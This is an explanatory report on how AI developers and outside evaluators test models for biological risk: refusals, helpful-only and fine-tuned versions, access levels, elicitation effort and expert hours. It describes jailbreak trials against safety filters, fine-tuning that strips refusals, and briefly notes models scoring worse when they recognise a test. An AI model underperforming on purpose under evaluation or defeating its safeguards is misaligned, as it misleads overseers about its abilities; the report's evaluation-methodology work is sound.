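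In its ABLE runs, GPT-5.5 often refused at first and then continued with material that met some of the test's criteria. On one task, every run included a refusal, yet the raw score was above zero. Refusal correction discards every run that includes a refusal, so it loses some evidence that the model has the ability. The refusal rate overstates how well the model withholds help, because it counts partly useful answers as successful refusals.

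A corrected score is adequate when refusals are rare, but readers also need the refusal rate when refusals are common. SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90%. It also cautions that corrected scores measure performance on the questions a model answered, not how much help a user of the finished product would get. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of these problems.

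### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results for a model both with and without its safeguards. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. Results from this model approximate the harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards, stealing the model or training the refusals away. Post-mitigation results give a lower bound on what people can get from the product as sold, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards.

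The two results together produce four cases, and each calls for a different response:

| Ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Strong | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Weak | Possibly safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
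| Dangerous ability found | Strong | Possibly safe as a restricted service; the developer must guard the weights |
| Dangerous ability found | Weak | Not ready for any release |

If a developer reports only that a model refuses dangerous requests, readers don't know whether a thief would gain anything by stealing it. They also can't tell whether customers can use a dangerous ability if the developer reports only that the model has one.

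Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with older models and questions about chemistry. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had similar accuracy, at 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, while OpenAI could have offered o1 as a service and concentrated on protecting its weights. The figures are rough because the compliance test had only 39 questions and the researchers, who had no access to pre-mitigation versions, estimated ability from multiple-choice questions that the models rarely refused.

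They also found that companies rarely reported both results. Google tested only the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it refused. For Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, Meta published a single sentence on the help its largest version might give a malicious user, and did not make clear whether the tested version had safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 was the exception and gave figures for both.

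Bowen and colleagues argue that tests should guide planning as well as show that a model is safe. Refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and tests of a model's full ability show what would happen if the safeguards failed. Some may object that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model cannot help to make a weapon or that it reliably refuses to. This objection has lost much of its force for biology, because Anthropic relies on safeguards for CB-1 and on a lack of ability for CB-2, and so needs both kinds of evidence for a single release.

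The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment suggests that even two results may be too few. The model refused nothing and scored about the same as its predecessor without any safeguards, and it refused everything with all of them on. A reader could not have learned from either result that the trained refusals were missing, which showed up only in a version that had refusal training but no filters. When a developer relies on several layers of protection, readers need a result for each layer.

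None of this requires a developer to publish hazardous content, since refusal rates and scores contain no instructions. If even these seem too sensitive, Bowen and colleagues would accept the developer stating publicly whether the model crossed a threshold and giving the full results to a government institute.

### When removing safeguards lowers performance

A model without refusals is sometimes less able than the version with them, although the argument for helpful-only testing assumes otherwise. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training used to make a model helpful-only can damage its performance.

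A small loss of capability in the helpful-only version could change a developer's conclusion. For example, a developer might conclude that a capability is absent if the model scores below 60%. If the released model would score 63% without refusals, but the helpful-only version scores five points lower, the developer measures 58% and wrongly concludes that the capability is absent. Readers would think this null result came from the best possible version.

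Helpful-only training does not always damage a model's capabilities. When Bowen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, the models refused far less often but answered multiple-choice chemistry questions about as accurately as before. This may not hold for long tasks, where small losses at each step can add up.

Developers can check for damage by giving both versions the same harmless questions, which neither should refuse. If the helpful-only version does worse, it has probably lost some ability on the hazardous questions too. Developers can also run both versions on the biology tests. Because each score is a lower bound on what the model can do, the higher score is the better estimate. Developers who disclose only the helpful-only score should at least say whether anyone compared the two versions.

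### Early versions and short windows

Outside testers often receive a model that is still changing. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots can differ substantially from the released model and are often less capable. Under their standard, developers should identify the version behind each result. If nobody tested the released version, the developer should estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the tested version. There is no established method for this, so they would accept a comparison on a test that isn't too easy for either version, or a short account of the training between the two.

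Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 shows why the estimate matters. Most of the human testing used an earlier helpful-only version. The experts had a low opinion of that version's ideas and judgment, but their opinion applies to the released model only if later training did not improve either much.

Refusals also change between versions. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that xAI's Grok 4.6 did much better on a biology refusal test than versions of the model the company had tested earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate with filters off rose from 2.1% to 100% in less than two weeks. A report on the early variant alone would have been too pessimistic about the model OpenAI released. A drop in refusals would be more dangerous, because the public would have a reassuring result for a version that no longer existed.

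Testers often have little time with a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, they argue, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs. If an ability takes time to bring out, failing to find it in a short test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

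SecureBio had six working days with GPT-5.5 and 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra, counting from first access to final report. The final GPT-6.2 Astra candidates arrived on November 6, so it had only about a week with them. Readers need to know when each version arrived, because a single figure for the whole period can hide a late change. They also need to know how many people worked during that time.

Starting earlier would not solve the problem by itself. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change significantly during a window of 20 business days before release, so a longer test may describe a model further from the one people will use. A sensible compromise is to run the slow tests on an early version and repeat a smaller set on the final one. SecureBio's second round of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra did this for refusals, and without it the public would not know that OpenAI's correction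 worked.

### Three proposed levels of access

"External testing" can describe almost any of these arrangements. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, so that developers and testers could state more exactly what they had agreed:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, with visible reasoning, several checkpoints, helpful-only versions and filters that testers can turn off | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
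| AL2 | All of AL1, plus unrestricted fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus technical settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal workings and direct access to the filters | All of AL2, plus full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

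Researchers call AL1 black-box access because testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues think it may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for an even larger jump or when the release decision depends on the results.

AL1 is more demanding than its name suggests. GPT-5.5's testers fell well short of it, with only six working days and no access to a helpful-only version. SecureBio had the right versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, but five fewer working days than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case in which outsiders had tested a closed model with full access to its internal workings.

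For biology, fine-tuning is probably the biggest gain in moving from AL1 to AL2, because it lets testers look for knowledge that training has suppressed. Word probabilities mainly make estimates more precise, which helps little if the test misses the ability altogether.

The labels combine access to the model, information about it and time, but companies may offer different levels of each, a weakness that Charnock and colleagues partly acknowledge. A tester might have fine-tuning access for one week, or the ordinary product for a month. Calling either arrangement "AL1" or "AL2" would hide the shortfall, so a disclosure should still list access, information and time separately. The levels also rest on what companies have made public and on one reading of the EU code.

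Companies have reasons to limit access, since a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to do harm, word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues believe that temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and access through the developer's own servers can solve most of these problems, and that companies could offer AL2 now. Their case is strongest for helpful-only versions, which OpenAI has already given to SecureBio more than once.

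### What access governments get

Government testers may get more access than private ones, but the public learns less about the terms. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Earlier agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes five companies in total, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

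NIST adds that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. That would make CAISI's null results more informative than those from tests of a public product. But developers may not always do this, and a model with reduced safeguards may still refuse the questions that matter. If a system card reports only that CAISI tested the model, readers cannot tell which version CAISI had.

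More recent US arrangements are harder to assess. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* as a test of the models' hacking ability, so readers can't assume that a model tested under it has had a biology test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the framework. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

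Access became less certain in the same month for the UK's AI Security Institute, which has usually tested leading models before release. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models affected. All three came out on September 22, two days before the first report of the request. If the companies complied, the institute could not have tested them before release. A system card may therefore lack a UK result because of a diplomatic decision, in which case the absence is not evidence about the model either way.

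## How hard was the model pushed to show what it can do?

Even a helpful-only model can do badly on a biology test if the testers ask each question once, allow little reasoning and provide no tools. People who want to misuse a model have no reason to accept those limits. Readers therefore need to know which elicitation methods the testers used and how extensively.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, could raise the model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Developers now build several of these techniques into their models, so how much testers can still raise scores varies a lot between models and tasks.

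### What each method adds

Changing the prompt is the easiest method. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested CWM, an open-weight programming model, with a range of standing instructions and reported the best result it saw. On text-only chemistry and biology questions, CWM seemed to do best with no standing instructions. CWM and one of the comparison models sometimes answered multiple-choice questions in the wrong format, so Meta had another model extract their answers before scoring. Without that step, some correct answers could have counted as errors.

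Testers can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Many models have a setting for this, and its effect can be very large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models from August 2025, gives scores at three settings. These are the larger model's results on some general tests, in percent:

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | High effort with tools |
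|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 19.0 |

A tester who left reasoning effort on low would have recorded barely half of the model's real score in mathematics. But more reasoning doesn't always help. On a hard set of health questions, the smaller model scored 12.9% at medium effort and 10.8% at high effort. Testers should therefore try more than one setting and report the best result.

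Tools, which let a model run calculations or look things up, added 5.4 points in mathematics at high effort but less than one point on the science questions. Web search seems to matter more in biology, where OpenAI has found that it substantially improves results on its risk tests. It also lets a model find the answers to a published test, so OpenAI blocked certain websites and had people review any run that looked like cheating. The score will be too high if testers block too few sites, but blocking too many deprives the model of information that a real user would have.

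A model scores higher when testers give it several attempts and keep the best result. If a model succeeds on a fraction q of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examines reports on models from spring 2025, gives an example from AI research tasks. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 with one attempt, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72.

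Scoring a model on the best of several attempts makes sense only if the user could also recognize the best one. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, but a novice with ten laboratory plans may have no way to tell which one is right without trying them all. A best-of-ten score therefore overstates what the novice would get from the model, while a single-attempt score understates what an expert could get by discarding the bad answers. Readers need to know how many attempts the model had and who or what chose the best one.

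The software around the model, or scaffold, can also affect test results, because it determines how the model uses tools and carries work from one step to the next. According to AI Lab Watch, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so better elicitation may not explain the whole difference.

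AI Lab Watch also discusses what appears to be the cybersecurity case that Barnett and Thiergart described, and names Meta as the company whose tests produced the low first score. The model had no dangerous hacking ability even after other researchers raised that score to 100%. Meta's conclusion was therefore correct, but its tests could not have supported it.

Elicitation gaps are sometimes small. In hacking tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried several extra methods, including further training on successful examples and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. The model had already been trained extensively to use tools and complete long tasks, which probably left less for the testers to gain. OpenAI's scaffolds were also fairly simple, so better ones might have added more.

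Most of these measurements come from mathematics, hacking and AI research, where a computer can check the answers. They show that poor elicitation can hide much of a model's ability, but a reader can't use them to calculate how many points to add to a biology score.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and also make it better at a particular kind of work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work and notes that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, instead of testing a retrained version.

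The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, access to relevant biology data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to search the web and to do better on biology problems, using the highest reasoning setting throughout.

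They compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the fine-tuned model did as follows:

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Above the approximate expert score of 20% | Lower |
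| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | Above a strong expert's 63%, below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the median expert's 42% | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below a strong expert's 36.4% | Lower |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Results were similar on SecureBio's four tests, where the fine-tuned model performed, on average, about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web search.

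This is much better evidence than a test of the released version, because the researchers had OpenAI's own training methods and a larger budget than most attackers would. But the verdict depends heavily on the two protocol tests, because the model beat strong experts on one of the four tests and passed the approximate expert score on another. The verdict also depends on o3 being safe. When o3 was released, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and AI Lab Watch argued that o3's biology scores did not rule out a dangerous capability. If o3 was close to the threshold, a model that scored slightly lower may have been close to it too.

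The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. That error makes their conclusion more cautious. However, if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, open-weight models can still pass a dangerous level in small steps. The researchers recognize this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

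They also list reasons why their attempt may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and an attacker might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The scores are therefore still lower bounds on what the model can do.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method before the release. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

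Some of the changes affected the evidence directly. OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory protocols, reported refusals before and after fine-tuning, and created the test that uses unpublished protocols. An earlier version of its test on published protocols had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. That test was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

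OpenAI rejected a recommendation to use best-of-several scaffolding in all the evaluations. It had already tried some scaffolding elsewhere and expected only limited further gains. That expectation may be right, but the method remains untested in the part of the study that matters most for judging biological risk.

METR (2025) considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled. The exception was clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers know a good deal about how hard OpenAI pushed the model, but can't tell how far the result was from the level that would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

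METR's task was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to assess the decision to release the weights. The review left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which a novice could then download. Neither would need to have planned an attack when the model was retrained.

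### Later open-weight releases

Meta's assessment of CWM, dated May 2026, does not include malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. However, it called testing with malicious fine-tuning valuable and said it intended to explore it for future open models.

That assumption is hard to defend for published weights. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with people who lack that skill, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Meta's comparison with other models is a better argument. CWM performed at or below the level of Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b on the biology and chemistry tests, so it may have added little to what people could already download. But Meta compared the models without fine-tuning, and CWM could in principle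 gain more from it than the others.

Fine-tuning a strong open-weight model is also becoming more convenient, for attackers as well as legitimate users. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) announced the release of a much larger model's weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software, available with the release, that supports two common kinds of further training.

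### Can fine-tuning recover a hidden ability?

Refusals are the simplest way for a test to understate a model's ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0% on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline. The extra biology training explains some of the improvement, but much of the ability must have been in the model already.

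Developers can also try to keep an ability from forming by removing hazardous material from the training data. This is harder to test, because failure after fine-tuning could mean that the knowledge is absent or that the testers did not train the model well enough. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes an evaluation framework for models trained on DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2, and reports that knowledge the filtering was meant to exclude could persist inside the models. The researchers recovered it by fine-tuning and by probing, which means reading information from a model's internal activity instead of from its answers. The finding may not apply to chatbots trained mainly on text.

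OpenAI's study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. OpenAI had used only about half as much biology-related data in the early training of gpt-oss, but the two models performed similarly on biology once their refusals were removed. Reducing the data had little visible effect, so a developer's statement that it "filtered biology data" should not count for much unless tests show that the filtering worked.

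In a more direct experiment, researchers would train a model to fail at a task it can do, unless the prompt contains a password. Other testers, who don't know the password, would then try to recover the ability by fine-tuning. Because the model is known to have the ability, this would be a positive control for elicitation.

Such an experiment has limits even when the recovery succeeds. An ability hidden by a short period of training may be easier to restore than one suppressed in some other way. Fine-tuning also needs good examples, or at least a reliable way to grade answers. Testers can get these for ordinary laboratory problems, but they will have few for the work of scarce experts, which is what matters for CB-2. Training can also teach a model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. Testers can check for this by giving the same training to a model that they know lacks the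 ability. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught the skill.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. If a model performs worse when it recognizes a test, a description of how hard the testers tried may overstate how much of the model's ability they drew out.

### Why naming a method is not enough

Two testers can run the same test in different formats and reach different conclusions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For its o3 report, OpenAI used a format where the model chooses a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format where the model must identify every correct answer.

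| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers (recommended) | 35% | 44% |

A reader who saw only the single-answer scores, and did not know how the format affected them, could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology troubleshooting than its predecessor. The harder format showed a clear improvement. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score that the easier format could usefully measure. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio did not publish its recommendation until after the o3 report, so this was not concealment. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

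The format can also distort comparisons with people. The published expert scores for this test come from the harder format, so a report that compares them with a model's single-answer score will overstate how well the model did against the experts.

"Custom fine-tuning was used" is a similarly weak statement, because it could describe months of work on expert biology data or a single afternoon of training on general science. McCaslin and colleagues, citing an earlier argument by Adler, say that readers learn much more from being told what type of data and which methods were used.

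In an invented example of an informative statement, a developer reports that it trained the model on 3,000 expert-graded answers about laboratory troubleshooting, spent $400,000 on computing, and stopped training once the score on a separate set of questions had failed to rise in three successive checks. The type of data shows whether the training matched the skill in question. Readers can compare the cost with what an attacker could afford. The stopping rule shows whether the developer stopped because the model was no longer improving or because time ran out.

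Published reports already contain parts of such a statement. OpenAI described the kinds of data it used for gpt-oss and the scale of the budget it had in mind. In its hacking tests, it used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training. For CWM, Meta gave each model ten attempts at each hacking challenge, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. It chose that limit because successful attempts usually finished well before then and extra time produced almost no more successes. Readers can judge whether the limit was reasonable because Meta disclosed its length and the reasons for it.

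Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also considered whether publishing their approach would help attackers. They decided that a high-level account was worth the risk, but kept the fine-tuned weights private. Their paper shows that a developer can disclose a good deal about its elicitation without releasing the dangerous version of the model.

### Results under rising effort

The most useful evidence about elicitation is often a set of scores for the same model as the testers try harder. If the score is still rising at the end, a null result is premature. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example for an imaginary model:

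| Setup (invented) | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, average of five runs | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| Better scaffold, average of five runs | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| Better scaffold, more resources, best of five | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

If the developer had set a rule-out threshold of 60%, it could have stopped after either of the first two setups and truthfully published a null result. With more effort, the same model exceeds the threshold.

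The table also shows why readers need the details of each step. The better scaffold added 5.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so the gain could be due to chance. The last step added 11.1 points, which is too much to be chance alone, but in that step the testers both gave the model more resources and kept its best answers instead of averaging. Keeping the best of five would raise the score even if the extra resources did nothing. Another run with more resources and an average score would separate the two effects.

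Readers can compare the gain from the latest increase in computing time with the gap that remains to the threshold. For example, testers might double the computing time twice for each of two models, with a threshold of 60%. One model scores 40%, 41% and 41.5%, while the other scores 40%, 47% and 54%. Both final results are null. Another doubling would probably bring the second model to the threshold, while the first would need a different method to get close.

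A score that has stopped rising is more reassuring, but only about the method the testers varied. METR had asked OpenAI for plots of how gpt-oss's scores changed with more computing. On the multiple-choice test of hands-on biology knowledge, OpenAI had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. More answers per question did not improve the score, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the method was not an effective way to elicit more ability.

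That conclusion is fair for voting, but voting can hide correct answers. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With enough votes, the wrong answer will almost always win. Yet in ten independent attempts, the model would give the right answer at least once more than 99% of the time, and a user who could recognize it would benefit. The flat result therefore rules out voting as an easy way to improve the model's answers, but it is little evidence of how an expert could use them.

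Developers can also use a rising curve to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. OpenAI's researchers estimated from gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges that solving 75% of them would take 367 attempts per challenge. They thought that a well-resourced attacker might manage this when searching for flaws in publicly available code, but that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed. In biology, making that many attempts would be easy if the user needed only text and could pick out a good answer, but much harder if every answer needed its own laboratory experiment.

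## Who did the testing, and for how many hours?

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is unusually specific about its testers. Three SecureBio staff members, all with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. The report gives their fields, which include neurovirology, immunity, gut microbiology and bacterial evolution, but not their names.

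The testers were working biologists with relevant training, and their 22 hours of testing amounted to a few days' work. They wanted to find out how willing the model was to answer high-risk questions and how far its knowledge went. They found that its scientific reasoning was strong, and SecureBio concluded that its potential to help expert attackers plan remained a critical concern. The 22 hours therefore matter mostly for judging whether the testers missed something worse.

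The total is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers divided it. An even split would give each person about seven hours. It would also give each of the eight fields listed in the report less than three hours across two checkpoints, though the real split may have been very different.

Refusals also took up an unknown share of the testing time. They affected virology more than other topics, so the testers probably learned least about virology, which is the most important field.

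SecureBio also doesn't give a stopping rule. The experts had nearly run out of ideas if they stopped because several hours had produced nothing new, but they may have had many left if they stopped because their access was ending.

### How much can testers find in 22 hours?

A simple model of searching shows what a number of hours is worth. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and a team finds such things at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that the team has still found nothing after T hours is e^(−rT), so the sensitivity of the search is

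s = 1 − e^(−rT)

The average time to a discovery is 1/r. If it is 10 hours, a 22-hour search has an 89% chance of success. If it is 100 hours, the chance is 20%. With the starting probability of 30% and the false-alarm rate of 5% used earlier, a null result would lower the probability to about 5% in the first case and 27% in the second.

| Hours of searching | Average discovery takes 10 hours | 30 hours | 100 hours |
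|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (about one field's share of 22) | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| 22 | 89% | 52% | 20% |
| 150 (Anthropic's total in 2023) | over 99% | 99% | 78% |

The top row shows why hours per topic matter. If only one tester could recognize a certain danger, and spent three hours on it, the other 19 hours would not increase the chance of finding it. If refusals wasted half of the 22 hours, the chance of finding a danger would fall from 89% to 67%.

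Readers rarely know the average discovery time, and a failed search should raise their estimate of it. Suppose the capability exists, and averages of 10 hours and 100 hours seem equally likely at first. The 22-hour search then has a 54% chance of finding it. If that search fails, the average is probably 100 hours, so repeating the search for another 22 hours would have only a 28% chance, about half that of the first attempt.

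The formula overestimates what testers will find, because it assumes they keep having new ideas at a steady rate, when real testers try their best ideas first. If none of the testers would recognize the dangerous answer, r is zero and more time doesn't help.

### Hours, days and attempts

Reports measure effort in units that can't be converted into one another. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six working days. Three people working full time over that period would have had 144 hours, about six and a half times what the experts spent on manual questioning. The length of access limits how much testers could work but shows little about how much they did. Similarly, METR could send requests to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to complete its five tasks, but that doesn't show how many people worked on them.

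Automated testing can make thousands of attempts in a week. SecureBio ran the 322 questions of its Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times each on GPT-5.5, for a total of at least 3,220 answers. The resulting score had a margin of 0.3 points, but it applies only to those questions. A human tester can notice a strange answer and follow it up, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

Counts of attempts and counts of hours can seem to contradict each other when tests define success differently. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes tests of filters meant to stop Claude from helping with weapons. In one test, a computer generated 10,000 prompts designed to get past the safeguards, and 4.4% of them succeeded, down from 86% without the filters. In another, people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an earlier version, and none fully succeeded. The automated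 test counted every harmful answer as a success, while the people had to find a single method that worked on ten forbidden questions, which researchers call a universal jailbreak.

That second definition disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His point applies to any statement of hours, because "nothing found in 3,000 hours" means little until the tester defines what would have counted as a find.

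### When thousands of hours were not enough

Anthropic's experience with those filters is the best public example of testers finding nothing for a long time and then breaking through. It concerns safeguards rather than what the model knows, but the relationship between time spent searching and the chance of finding something is the same.

In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to defeat a prototype of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. In February 2025 it opened an updated version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

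The later break is consistent with the earlier result, even if the filters were equally hard to beat in both trials. Setting e^(−rT) to 5% gives a version of the rule of three for time, so finding nothing in 3,000 hours means the discovery rate is below about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At that limit, another 3,700 hours would produce three or four discoveries on average. If the true rate was instead one per 3,700 hours, as the public trial suggests, a 3,000-hour search would have found nothing 44% of the time.

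The filters were not the same, however. The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and Anthropic had changed it before the public trial. Public participants also had an automatic grader that showed immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to attacks. These differences made the public trial easier for attackers, so they may account for part of the change.

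The number of hours per success also depends heavily on the definition of success. It is 3,700 if only the universal jailbreak counts, and 925 if everyone who got all eight answers counts. A thousand people trying for four hours each would spend more time than the whole public trial, though either figure sounds high for one attacker.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead measures effort by timing how long its own experts take to defeat a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, compares the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new method. The institute expected novices to need far longer. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

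Each of these times comes from one test, so chance could explain part of the difference. Under the search formula, if the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but "40 times" is a very rough estimate. It also doesn't apply to the whole industry, since the institute found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available methods.

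The figures of seven hours and 3,700 hours would not be comparable even if the systems tested were the same. The institute counted the time its experts took to succeed, whereas Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, including the hundreds who failed. Anthropic's participants averaged only about 11 hours each. Readers need to know whether a large total came from a few people working for weeks or many people trying for an afternoon.

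More recent tests use different measures. In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, according to The Decoder. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend on jailbreaks for chemical, biological and hacking requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models it tested. Readers can compare these costs with an attacker's budget, but the estimates depend on the tester's assumptions about prices and skill.

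Testing safeguards is in one respect easier than testing ability, because people attacking a filter have a list of questions and some idea of a full answer. People looking for the limits of a model's biological knowledge may get a dangerous answer and not notice, so their hours are less useful unless they have the right expertise.

### Which experts for which question?

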